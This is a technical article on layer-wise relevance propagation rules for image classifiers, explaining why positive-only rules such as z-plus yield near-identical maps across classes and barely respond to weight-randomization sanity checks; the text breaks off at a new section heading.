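# Class insensitivity and rank collapse in positive-only relevance propagation

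## Relevance propagation and the rules that keep only positive contributions

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains the output of a neural network. It passes the network's score for one class, say "cat", backward through the layers until every pixel of the input image holds a share of it. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They defined it mainly by the constraint that the total score should stay the same from layer to layer, and many ways of dividing the score satisfy that constraint.

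One popular relevance propagation rule passes back only the positive contributions, which are the evidence for a class, and drops the evidence against it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf note in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that researchers have used it to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The maps it produces tend to look clean, but they also tend to look alike whichever class is being explained, which is a problem for a method meant to explain classifications.

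### The forward pass and the seed

Most of the work on this problem concerns image classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A neuron $k$ in such a network multiplies each activation $a_j$ from the layer below by a weight $w_{jk}$, adds up the results together with a bias $b_k$, and replaces a negative total by zero:

$$a_k = \max(0, z_k), \qquad z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k .$$

The product $a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of input $j$ to neuron $k$. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so each contribution has the same sign as its weight. The last layer has no ReLU. It produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

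An attribution map is meant to show which parts of the input mattered for a prediction, and by how much. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. For an image, the vector has one number per pixel, and software usually rescales these numbers before displaying them as a picture. After rescaling, two maps that differ only by a positive constant factor look identical.

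LRP assigns each neuron and pixel a number called its relevance. The backward pass starts from a seed, a vector with one entry per class. The seed usually holds the logit of the explained class in that class's position and zeros everywhere else. The backward pass then divides each neuron's relevance $R_k$ among its inputs, and each input's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons above it. ReLUs pass relevance through unchanged. The rules differ only in how they divide $R_k$ among the inputs.

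### The rules

The z rule splits relevance in proportion to all signed contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k .$$

In a network made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, applying the basic rule at every layer gives the same map as multiplying the gradient of the logit by the input, pixel by pixel. The rule divides by $z_k$, which can be close to zero, so Bach and colleagues also proposed the epsilon rule, which adds a small constant with the same sign as $z_k$ to the denominator.

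The z-plus rule keeps the positive contributions and ignores the rest. With $w^+$ for the positive part of a weight,

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}\, R_k .$$

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions as two separate pools, and divides each pool by its own total:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+} - \beta\, \frac{a_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0 .$$

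Setting alpha to 1 and beta to 0 gives back the z-plus rule, and the other common setting is alpha-2 beta-1. (Readers who go back to the 2015 paper will find a plus sign in front of beta and the condition $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Later papers flipped the sign.)

The gamma rule, which comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, sits between z and z-plus. It keeps the negative contributions but gives extra weight to the positive ones:

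$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\, R_k .$$

At $\gamma = 0$, the gamma rule is the z rule, ignoring biases. If we divide the numerator and denominator by $\gamma$ and let $\gamma$ grow, the terms that had no factor of $\gamma$ vanish and only the positive parts remain, so the limit is the z-plus rule. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) list this limit as a known result in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, and add that the gamma rule has recently been used to explain Transformers and Mamba-type networks.

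Pixel values can be negative, so they need a separate rule. If they lie between a lowest value $l_j \le 0$ and a highest value $h_j \ge 0$, the bounded-input rule distributes relevance in proportion to $a_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - h_j w_{jk}^-$, which is never negative.

All of these rules are still in use. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares the epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta rules on one fixed model.

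### One neuron with three inputs

Take a neuron with no bias, input activations 3, 1 and 2, and weights 1, 1 and −0.5. The contributions are 3, 1 and −1, so the neuron's activation is 3. Suppose it has received a relevance of 12 from the layers above.

| Rule | Input 1 (contribution 3) | Input 2 (contribution 1) | Input 3 (contribution −1) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z | 12 | 4 | −4 | 12 |
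| gamma, γ = 0.25 | 11.25 | 3.75 | −3 | 12 |
| gamma, γ = 2.25 | 9.75 | 3.25 | −1 | 12 |
| z-plus | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| alpha-2 beta-1 | 18 | 6 | −12 | 12 |

In the alpha-2 beta-1 row, input 3 receives two thirds as much relevance as input 1, with the opposite sign, even though it has only a third of the influence. The rule assigns a fixed total of −12 to the negative contributions, however small they are, and input 3 makes the only one.

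If the negative weight is strengthened to −1.95, input 3 contributes −3.9 and the neuron's activation falls almost to zero. If the neuron still holds a relevance of 12, the z rule now gives 360, 120 and −468. This is the instability that Bach and colleagues warned about. It arises mainly when rules are mixed, because with the z rule in every layer above and the logit as seed, the neuron's relevance would shrink along with its activation. The z-plus rule gives 9, 3 and 0, as before. This stability is the rule's main attraction, but the drawback is that the split is the same whether input 3 barely opposes the neuron or nearly switches it off.

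### Propagation matrices and conservation

Each rule is linear in the relevance it receives, so one matrix can describe a whole layer. Let row $j$ stand for an input and column $k$ for a neuron in the layer above, and let the entry $M_{jk}$ be the fraction of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes to input $j$:

$$M^{z}_{jk} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}, \qquad M^{+}_{jk} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}, \qquad M^{-}_{jk} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^-} .$$

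Relevance moves down one layer by $R^{(l-1)} = M_l R^{(l)}$, where $M_l$ is the layer's propagation matrix. The z-plus rule uses $M^+$, the alpha-beta rule uses $\alpha M^+ - \beta M^-$, and the gamma rule uses $M^z$ with $w$ replaced by $w + \gamma w^+$ and the bias omitted. The example neuron's column is $(1, \tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$ under the z rule, $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14, 0)$ under z-plus, and $(\tfrac32, \tfrac12, -1)$ under alpha-2 beta-1.

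All three columns sum to one, which is what conservation means here. The total relevance after the step is $\mathbf{1}^\top M_l R^{(l)}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If every column of $M_l$ sums to one, then $\mathbf{1}^\top M_l = \mathbf{1}^\top$ and the total is unchanged. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares conservation to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. Under the z-plus rule the entries are also non-negative, so each column is a probability distribution over the inputs, which is not the case under the other rules.

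Biases are the most common exception to conservation. If the example neuron keeps its original weights but has a bias of 1, $z_k$ rises to 4. The z rule then distributes 9, 3 and −3 to the inputs, a total of 9, and the remaining 3 stay with the bias. In general, a neuron passes on the fraction $1 - b_k/z_k$ of its relevance, which exceeds one if the bias is negative. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) treats a positive bias as an extra input that can absorb relevance, whereas *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) leaves biases out of the backward pass.

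The other exception is a neuron with no positive contributions, for which the z-plus denominator is zero. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) sets the whole column to zero in that case, so any relevance the neuron holds disappears. If biases are zero or negative, no relevance is lost, because such a hidden neuron never fires and has none. A positive bias can make it fire, and any relevance it then receives is lost. The alpha-2 beta-1 rule has the opposite problem when a neuron has no negative contributions. The second pool is then empty, and the column sums to 2.

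Chaining the steps gives the whole map. With $s$ for the seed and $n$ layers,

$$R^{(0)} = M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n\, s .$$

The product $M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n$ is the backward product. Pooling layers can also be written as matrices. For example, the matrix for max-pooling sends all of a pooled neuron's relevance to its largest input.

In this formula, the matrices depend on the image through the activations but are the same for every class. The class enters only through the seed. Since the usual seed has a single non-zero entry, the map for a class is that class's column of the backward product, multiplied by its logit. Maps for different classes can therefore look only as different as these columns, which tend to become parallel in a long product of non-negative matrices (rank-one convergence).

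### Where the positive-only rule came from

Three lines of work arrived at the z-plus rule, including the alpha-beta rule with beta set to zero and deep Taylor decomposition, where Montavon and colleagues got the name "z-plus". They treat a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs and look for a root point, a nearby input where that function is zero. Each input's share of the relevance is its first-order term in a Taylor expansion around the root point.

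The propagation rule depends on the direction in which one searches for the root. Inputs that follow a ReLU cannot be negative, so the root should not be either. Montavon and colleagues search along a line that scales the inputs with positive weights toward zero by a common factor $t$ and leaves the inputs with negative weights unchanged. At $t = 0$ only negative contributions remain, so a neuron with a zero or negative bias must be off, and a root must lie on the line. In the example with its original weights and no bias, the contributions sum to $4t - 1$, which reaches zero at $t = \tfrac14$. The root is the input $(0.75, 0.25, 2)$. The differences between the actual input and the root, times the weights, are 2.25, 0.75 and 0. They add up to the activation of 3, and scaling them up to the relevance of 12 gives 9, 3 and 0, the z-plus row of the table. A search toward the origin would have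 given the z rule instead. Input 3 gets no relevance because the search never moved it, so the derivation excludes negative evidence by its choice of root and does not show that such evidence is unimportant.

Repeating the step one layer down requires the ratio of relevance to activation to be roughly constant. Gu and colleagues object that relevance equals activation only in the last layer, but a near-constant ratio is a weaker condition than equality. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defends this condition on the ground that the ratio depends on any single activation only through two nested sums. This argument makes the condition plausible but doesn't bound how much the ratio can vary.

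Zhang and colleagues based Excitation Backprop on a model of visual attention. A random walker starts at an output neuron and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each next neuron with probability proportional to $a_j w_{jk}^+$. In the example, it moves to input 1 with probability 3/4 and to input 2 with probability 1/4. The map shows how likely the walker is to visit each location. Inputs with negative weights always inhibit the neuron above, so the walker never moves to them. The walk also stops before the pixels, which may be negative. According to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), LRP with the positive rule in every layer is equivalent to Excitation Backprop.

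### Why their authors wanted positive relevance

Signed rules are criticized in practice for producing noisy explanations. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) reports that the z rule usually gives a noisy explanation when applied to a whole network. The gradient of a deep ReLU network jumps as the input changes, even where the output changes smoothly. The 2017 tutorial shows this with a small network that computes the larger of two numbers. Near the point where the two are equal, gradient-based explanations switch abruptly from one input to the other, while the deep Taylor explanation shifts gradually. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) likewise gives robustness as the reason the gamma rule favors positive contributions.

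Montavon and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for keeping relevance positive. They call a map consistent if it is conservative and has no negative values. A consistent map must be zero everywhere when the network's score is zero, whereas a signed map could show strong positive and negative regions that cancel. They acknowledge that excluding negative values assumes that no pixel contradicts the presence of the object. This is a reasonable simplification for a detector that responds when it finds an object, but it would be a strange one for a choice between two similar breeds of dog, where evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

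Their experiments support the claim about noise. They trained a network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit from 4 to 9. With two layers of nonlinearity, squared gradients and ordinary Taylor expansion gave maps that they describe as "noisy and incomplete", while deep Taylor maps covered the digit. But the network had only one output, so they could not compare maps for different classes.

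They tried two larger networks on photographs, CaffeNet and the deeper GoogLeNet. Alpha-2 beta-1 worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse maps on GoogLeNet, and it produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. Deep Taylor maps looked similar in all these cases. The signed LRP maps, however, were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. The 2017 tutorial nevertheless made the positive rules the default, and advised switching to alpha-2 beta-1 if the maps were too diffuse or the user needed negative relevance. Each photograph, too, came with a map for only one class. Gu and colleagues later compared maps for several classes of the same image and found them almost identical.

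## Near-identical maps for different classes

Fix a network and an image, and let $E_c$ be the map that a method produces for class $c$. The method is class-insensitive if its maps for almost any two classes $c$ and $c'$ are nearly proportional:

$$E_c \approx \lambda\, E_{c'}, \qquad \lambda \neq 0 .$$

The number $\lambda$ depends on the pair of classes. Choosing another class can then make the map stronger or weaker, or flip its sign, but it can't move relevance from one part of the image to another.

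This failure is easy to overlook because a class-insensitive method can still produce maps that highlight real objects and change a great deal from one image to the next. Gu and colleagues found that z-plus maps are instance-specific, meaning that they vary with the image, but not class-discriminative, meaning that they don't single out the evidence for the class in question. If a photograph shows a zebra next to an elephant, a map that outlines both animals explains "zebra" no better than "elephant".

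### Two dogs, and a cat with a dog

One pair of similar maps does not establish class insensitivity, because some classes share most of their evidence. For example, if a network gives similar scores to two spaniel breeds for a photograph of a single spaniel, the ears, muzzle and fur count toward both breeds. Both maps should then cover the dog, and a correct method might separate them only by some detail of the coat.

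Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, encountered this problem when they placed pictures of two dogs in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. The network classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, the features of one dog influenced the score for the other dog's class. A map that marks both dogs may therefore be correct. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, accordingly expect maps for "airplane" and "barbell" to differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle".

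A cat and a dog in the same image are a fairer test. Their maps could reasonably overlap somewhat, since both animals have fur and eyes, but they should not be nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues tried this on VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the z-plus rule to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same image, rescaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. The L1 norm of the difference, which is the sum of its absolute values, was 0.000371.

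Even if this figure is an average per pixel and not a sum, it is about a tenth of one step on a 256-level gray scale, far too small to see. An average difference can look small when maps are sparse, because most pixels are near zero in both. But two maps that each had a different 1% of their pixels at full strength and the rest at zero would still differ by 0.02 on average, more than fifty times this figure.

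*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) reports a similar result on the slightly deeper VGG-19. The z-plus rule, in the form of deep Taylor decomposition, gave very similar maps for the classes bull mastiff and tiger cat.

### Comparisons across classes

Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem in Excitation Backprop in 2016. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, their map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. They developed a contrastive version of the method to address this, but did not examine how widespread the problem was.

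Gu and colleagues compared relevance maps for different classes in AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet. They applied the bounded-input rule in the first layer and the z-plus rule in every layer above it. For each test image, they made one map for each of the top three predicted classes and a fourth for ten classes together. They drew those ten at random from the 100 highest-scoring classes so that the starting relevance would be positive. The four maps were almost identical.

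Similar maps for the top three classes are weak evidence, because a network's top predictions are often similar classes. The ten random classes are a better test, but the paper relies on visual comparison and gives no similarity score. The photographs of zebras and elephants provide stronger evidence. On VGG16, the z-plus maps for the zebra and elephant classes were the same, and each showed both animals.

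The maps were also almost identical when Gu and colleagues explained individual neurons instead of classes. They used eight active neurons in the first dense layer of VGG16 and a picture that the network classified as a toyshop. To test whether the neurons responded to the same things, they used a contrastive variant of the method to choose a small patch of the image for each neuron, then replaced that patch with average pixel values. This sharply reduced that neuron's activation, often more than any other neuron's. The neurons therefore depended on different parts of the picture, which the original maps did not show.

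Sixt and colleagues measured the effect with a random-logit test. For each of 200 ImageNet validation images, they made one map for the correct class and one for a random class, then compared the two using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the z-plus rule and the other methods that show rank-one convergence, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods.

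Those remaining methods serve as a control. If the network used the same pixels in the same way for every class, their maps should have matched too. The test is better at detecting class insensitivity than at confirming that a map is correct, because noise can produce a low SSIM. A random class is also usually absent from the image, so nobody knows what its map should look like.

### Scale and sign

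The result of comparing two classes' maps depends on how researchers rescale them. Each raw map is scaled by its class's logit, so the two maps can differ a lot in magnitude even if their patterns are the same.

Suppose an image has four pixels, and relevance always falls on them in the proportions 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. A class with a logit of 12 then gets the map (6, 3.6, 2.4, 0). The table compares this map with the maps of two other classes, whose logits are 4 and −4. The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences.

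| Comparison with the map for logit 12 | Logit 4 | Logit −4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 distance between raw maps | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| L2 distance with negative values set to zero | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| L2 distance after stretching each map to the range 0 to 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Correlation | 1 | −1 |
| L2 distance after dividing each map by its total | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row shows all three maps as the same pattern. Stretching to the range from 0 to 1 removes a positive factor but inverts a negative map relative to the positive one. Dividing by the total also removes the sign. This works for the z-plus rule because conservation makes the total equal to the logit, whereas a signed map can have a total near zero for other reasons. The division removes only the class's score, which the user already has, and keeps the location information that the map is supposed to add.

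*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* measured the average L2 distance between the maps for two fixed classes over 1,000 ImageNet images. The distance was larger for deep Taylor decomposition than for two gradient-based methods that the paper calls class-insensitive, which seemed to suggest that deep Taylor decomposition was more sensitive to class. In the individual examples, however, the maps were almost the same when the two logits had the same sign. When only one logit was negative, the map for that class was zero everywhere, so the distance was large. The paper concludes that deep Taylor decomposition is also class-insensitive.

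A metric in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) is open to the same error. It compares the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, for example by their correlation, and counts low similarity as good. This choice avoids the problem of the two spaniels, since the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes rarely share evidence. But the lowest logit is usually negative, which flips the sign of its z-plus map. If the maps are perfectly class-insensitive, their correlation is then −1, the best possible score. Sixt and colleagues guarded against such flips in their weight-randomization test by also comparing each map with an inverted copy and keeping the higher SSIM.

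Discarding the sign can cause the opposite error. Software often displays the absolute value of a gradient. Zhang and colleagues point out that the gradients for "elephant" and for an artificial "non-elephant" class, made by negating all the output weights, have the same absolute value at every pixel although they are exact opposites. This may partly explain why papers disagree about whether plain gradients are class-sensitive. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that found gradient maps class-insensitive, while *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* counts them as class-sensitive.

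### Why images of single objects hid the failure

If an image contains one object, a correct map for its class and a map that ignores the class will both tend to cover that object. Sixt and colleagues give this as one reason researchers were slow to notice the problem, since the standard datasets MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet have a single object class per image. There is also no ground truth for how a network reaches its decision, so it is easy to blame the network for an odd map. In some applications the insensitivity may do little harm. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local features can predict the disease and the image contains no competing evidence.

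Localization tests can favor the class-insensitive method. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* used over 5,000 images with a hand-drawn box around the object. If the box held $n$ pixels, the score was the share of the $n$ most relevant pixels that fell inside it. On VGG-19, deep Taylor decomposition scored 0.427, while the epsilon rule, which the paper describes as class-sensitive, scored 0.307.

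Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used maps to draw boxes around the dominant object in about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Plain Excitation Backprop had the lowest error of the methods they compared, at 38.7%. Their contrastive version, which discriminates better between classes, had a much higher error because it usually marked only the most distinctive part of an object.

Photographs with several objects are a harder test. In their Pointing Game, Zhang and colleagues took the brightest point of the map for a category present in the image and counted a hit if the point lay on an object of that category. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which objects of that category covered less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category was present. With GoogLeNet on the PASCAL VOC photographs, Excitation Backprop scored 79.3% overall and 60.4%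 on the difficult subset. Always pointing at the center of the image scored 69.5% and 42.6%.

The method clearly beat the center baseline, but a map that found objects regardless of their class could do so too. The scores also come from maps at whichever intermediate layer worked best for each network, so they can't show how class-sensitive a z-plus map is after propagation through every layer.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the Pointing Game, applying it to ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The usual scoring counts a hit if any of several equally bright pixels lies on the object, which favors maps made of large uniform patches. The paper therefore also scores the maps after averaging them all over cells of 16 by 16 pixels. Under this fairer scoring, the gamma rule is among the leading methods on ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer. This is good evidence that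 its maps find objects, but it doesn't show how the maps would change if one explained a different class for the same image.

### Image grids

A grid of pictures from different classes makes the comparison stricter, because the classes occupy known and separate places. Rao and colleagues built two-by-two grids from ImageNet pictures that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They then explained a class that appeared in the grid and computed the share of all positive relevance that fell in its cell:

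$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive relevance in cell } i}{\text{positive relevance in the whole grid}} .$$

A perfect map scores 1. If a map ignored the class, each cell's share would stay the same whichever class was being explained. The four shares add up to 1, so the map's average score over the four classes would be exactly 0.25. Photographs of natural scenes have no such fixed baseline.

The best-performing method was a form of relevance propagation that used the z-plus rule in every convolutional layer except the first. It localized the correct cell well on VGG-19 and ResNet-152, even in maps propagated back to the input. Most gradient-based methods put positive relevance outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it.

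But this configuration used the epsilon rule in the dense layers at the top, and that rule keeps negative contributions. The networks in these tests score each position of the last convolutional layer separately and then pool the scores. The epsilon rule can therefore assign positive relevance to positions in the right cell and negative relevance elsewhere before the z-plus rule is applied.

Rao and colleagues explain the good localization by arguing that a rule that passes back only positive contributions preserves the sign of the relevance it receives, so the pattern of signs at the input depends largely on the top layers. To test this, they used the gamma rule in the convolutional layers and varied $\gamma$. Values up to 0.01 localized poorly at the input, while 0.1, 0.25 and the z-plus limit did well. They add that positive-only maps neglect the negative contributions at intermediate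 layers, which are part of the network's computation.

None of the configurations they describe uses the z-plus rule in the dense layers, so the grid results don't contradict the near-identical maps of Gu and colleagues or Sixt and colleagues. The score is also coarse, because a method could draw the same outlines in all four cells for every class and still score 1, as long as they were positive in the correct cell and negative in the others.

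Rao and colleagues built another version of the test, called DiFull, to deal with cases like the two dogs. Each picture gets its own classifier, with no connection to the other pictures, so their pixels can't affect its score. Relevance propagation did almost perfectly, but even a class-insensitive propagation rule could pass, because relevance has no path to the wrong picture. DiFull does detect methods that credit disconnected pixels. Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by averaged gradients, made this mistake when two corners showed the same class.

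### A test that swaps the class

Williamson and colleagues compare maps of the same image for the network's top two predicted classes. They select the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and measure how much the two selections overlap. Two unrelated selections would share about 5% of their pixels by chance. A method passes if a statistical test shows that the median overlap is below 50%. Multiplying a map by a positive number doesn't change which pixels are brightest, so the maps' scales don't affect the overlap.

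A large overlap can be correct if the top two classes are closely related, and the 50% threshold is a matter of judgment. The test covered only methods in the Grad-CAM family and a new contrastive one, not relevance propagation, but it shows that positive-only rules are not the only source of class insensitivity. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM failed with a ConvNeXt, a ResNet and a VGG network. With a DenseNet, it passed at the last convolutional layer but failed at the normalization layer after it.

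## Maps that barely change when weights are randomized

Another way to test an attribution method is to keep the class fixed and randomize the network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and checked whether the maps changed. They reasoned that the trained weights hold what the network has learned, so a method that gives much the same map without them can't explain what the network learned or help anyone find faults in it. They compare such a method to an edge detector, which uses no network but produces images strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

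### How the test works

The best-known version is the top-down randomization test:

1. Compute the map for an image and a class with the trained network.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random values, keep all the other layers, and compute the map for the same image and class again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

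Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, and to smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. A second version of the test randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. They measured the similarity between maps with SSIM, HOG similarity (which compares local edge directions), and the rank correlation of the pixels, both with and without their signs.

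For relevance propagation, the top-down order has a useful consequence. Activations flow upward, so randomizing the layers above layer $k$ leaves all activations up to that layer unchanged. The propagation matrices $M_1, \dots, M_k$ therefore stay the same too, and the map is

$$R^{(0)} = (M_1 M_2 \cdots M_k)\, R^{(k)} .$$

Only $R^{(k)}$, the relevance that arrives at layer $k$ from above, can change, so the test amounts to changing the seed partway down the network. If the product in brackets is close to rank one, a new $R^{(k)}$ can change the map's scale or sign but not its pattern.

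### The first results

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the randomization proceeded. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, gave almost the same picture throughout. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the original code caused part of this result by keeping Guided Backprop's maps identical in the early layers. But in their own runs, the maps still stayed the same when they randomized the last layer, so the main finding held.

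Two other methods, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, were harder to judge. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over scaled versions of the image before multiplying by the input. With both methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, and SSIM and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high. However, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline came from the multiplication by the input, because a picture multiplied by random numbers still shows much of its structure. The z rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, so its maps may also look stable even when their signs have changed completely.

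These first experiments did not cover the z-plus rule. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gave an early hint with LRP maps on VGG-16 in which a bird kept its structure after several blocks were randomized.

### Extending the test to positive-only rules

Sixt and colleagues ran the top-down test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images, using SSIM to measure how similar the maps stayed. They tested the z-plus rule, the alpha-beta rule, deep Taylor decomposition, Guided Backprop and several related methods. On both networks, the methods fell into the same two groups as in the random-logit test. In the group that included the z-plus rule, SSIM stayed close to 1 on VGG-16 even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers, while the other group's maps changed. Among the methods that modify backpropagation, only DeepLIFT passed. It propagates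 differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a z-plus map, because the map's total equals the logit, which random weights can turn negative. Sixt and colleagues corrected for these flips by also comparing with an inverted copy and keeping the higher SSIM. Taking the higher score slightly raises the measured similarity for every method, but it can't bring the SSIM of two unrelated maps close to 1.

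*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, a newer method that propagates relevance through non-negative weight matrices and, like the earlier methods, barely responds to randomized weights. When the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, the HOG similarity stayed at about 0.99 and the rank correlation at about 1.00. The paper attributes this to values that grow explosively in the non-negative stream, so that changes in the final layers have little effect. This explanation differs from rank-one convergence, but in both, the insensitivity results from the absence of negative entries.

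Randomizing weights may also be an unusually mild way to damage a network. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) deleted most of the weights in the top layers rather than randomizing them. They kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in the dense layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional kernel. The maps then lost much of their content, which had not happened with random weights, possibly because a full random layer still spreads relevance over many neurons below it, while a nearly empty one sends it to only a few. "Insensitive to later layers" is therefore too strong if it means that no change to those layers can alter the map.

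### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test can penalize good explanations and reward bad ones. They begin with the similarity measure. SSIM compares two maps patch by patch. For patches $A$ and $B$, it equals

$$m\cdot\frac{2\operatorname{cov}(A,B)+C}{\operatorname{var}(A)+\operatorname{var}(B)+C},$$

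where $m$ compares the patches' average values and is never larger than 1, and $C$ is a small constant. If the patches are uncorrelated, their covariance is zero and the whole expression is at most $C/(\operatorname{var}(A)+\operatorname{var}(B)+C)$. With $C = 0.0009$, the usual value for images scaled from 0 to 1, and a variance of 0.01 in each patch, that is about 0.04.

A method that outputs fresh random noise for every network would therefore score almost perfectly. Binder and colleagues prove that rank correlation and mean squared error have the same weakness. After normalization, two uncorrelated maps with means near zero have a mean squared error of 2. In the researchers' experiments, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2. Since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, some of their success on the test may be due to noise.

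This is a good reason to distrust a low similarity score, but it does not explain a high one. Adding independent noise can't raise the SSIM of two different maps to 1, so the failure of the z-plus rule still needs an explanation.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the noise matters by averaging each method's maps over 50 slightly perturbed copies of an image before comparing them. The scores of gradient-based methods got worse, as Binder and colleagues would expect, while those of the z-plus rule barely moved. But the largest SSIM difference between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore seems to account for only a modest part of the gap, although averaging 50 copies may leave some noise behind, and these runs randomized the networks from the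 bottom up.

### Features that the lower layers ignore

The remaining objections concern the randomized network itself. Suppose the intact lower layers compute features $\phi(x)$ and the upper layers apply $g$ to them, so the output is $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not respond to some pixel, neither does the output, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel no relevance either before or after $g$ is randomized. Binder and colleagues conclude that some similarity between the two maps is correct, and that only a less faithful method could avoid it.

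In one test on VGG-16, the network was kept up to layer 12 and everything above was randomized, with five random seeds. In the resulting maps, skin, grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant, while facial features and the outline of a fish stayed prominent. Maps that explained the total activation at layer 12 showed a similar pattern.

The argument holds for pixels that the lower layers ignore completely, but it doesn't settle how relevance should be distributed among the other pixels. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the lower layers respond to both animals, so randomized upper layers could shift relevance from one animal to the other without giving any to the grass. The argument also weakens as randomization reaches lower layers, because fewer intact layers remain to filter out parts of the image.

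The illustration is also somewhat circular. Its maps come from LRP with the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, where $\gamma$ ran from 1.0 to 0.01. This rule favors positive contributions, which is the behavior in dispute, so it could account for some of the maps' stability.

### Skip connections

A residual network adds each block's input to its output, so a signal can pass around a block with random weights. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34 and, for three images, plotted all 1,000 logits before and after. The old and new logits were clearly correlated. If the network's output has changed little, a faithful map should change little too.

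They then randomized a convolution in the last group of blocks and split the resulting LRP map into two parts. The part that passed through the skip connection barely changed. The part that passed through the random weights changed a lot, but it was weaker, and the map as a whole looked much the same.

This objection is convincing for tests that randomize one layer at a time. The top-down test, however, begins with the final dense layer, which has no skip connection around it. Randomizing its weights cuts the link between the features and the classes, so the new logits have no systematic relation to the old ones. Skip connections may still carry features past randomized blocks further down and make the maps on ResNet-50 more alike, but the z-plus rule also fails on VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

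### Large activations

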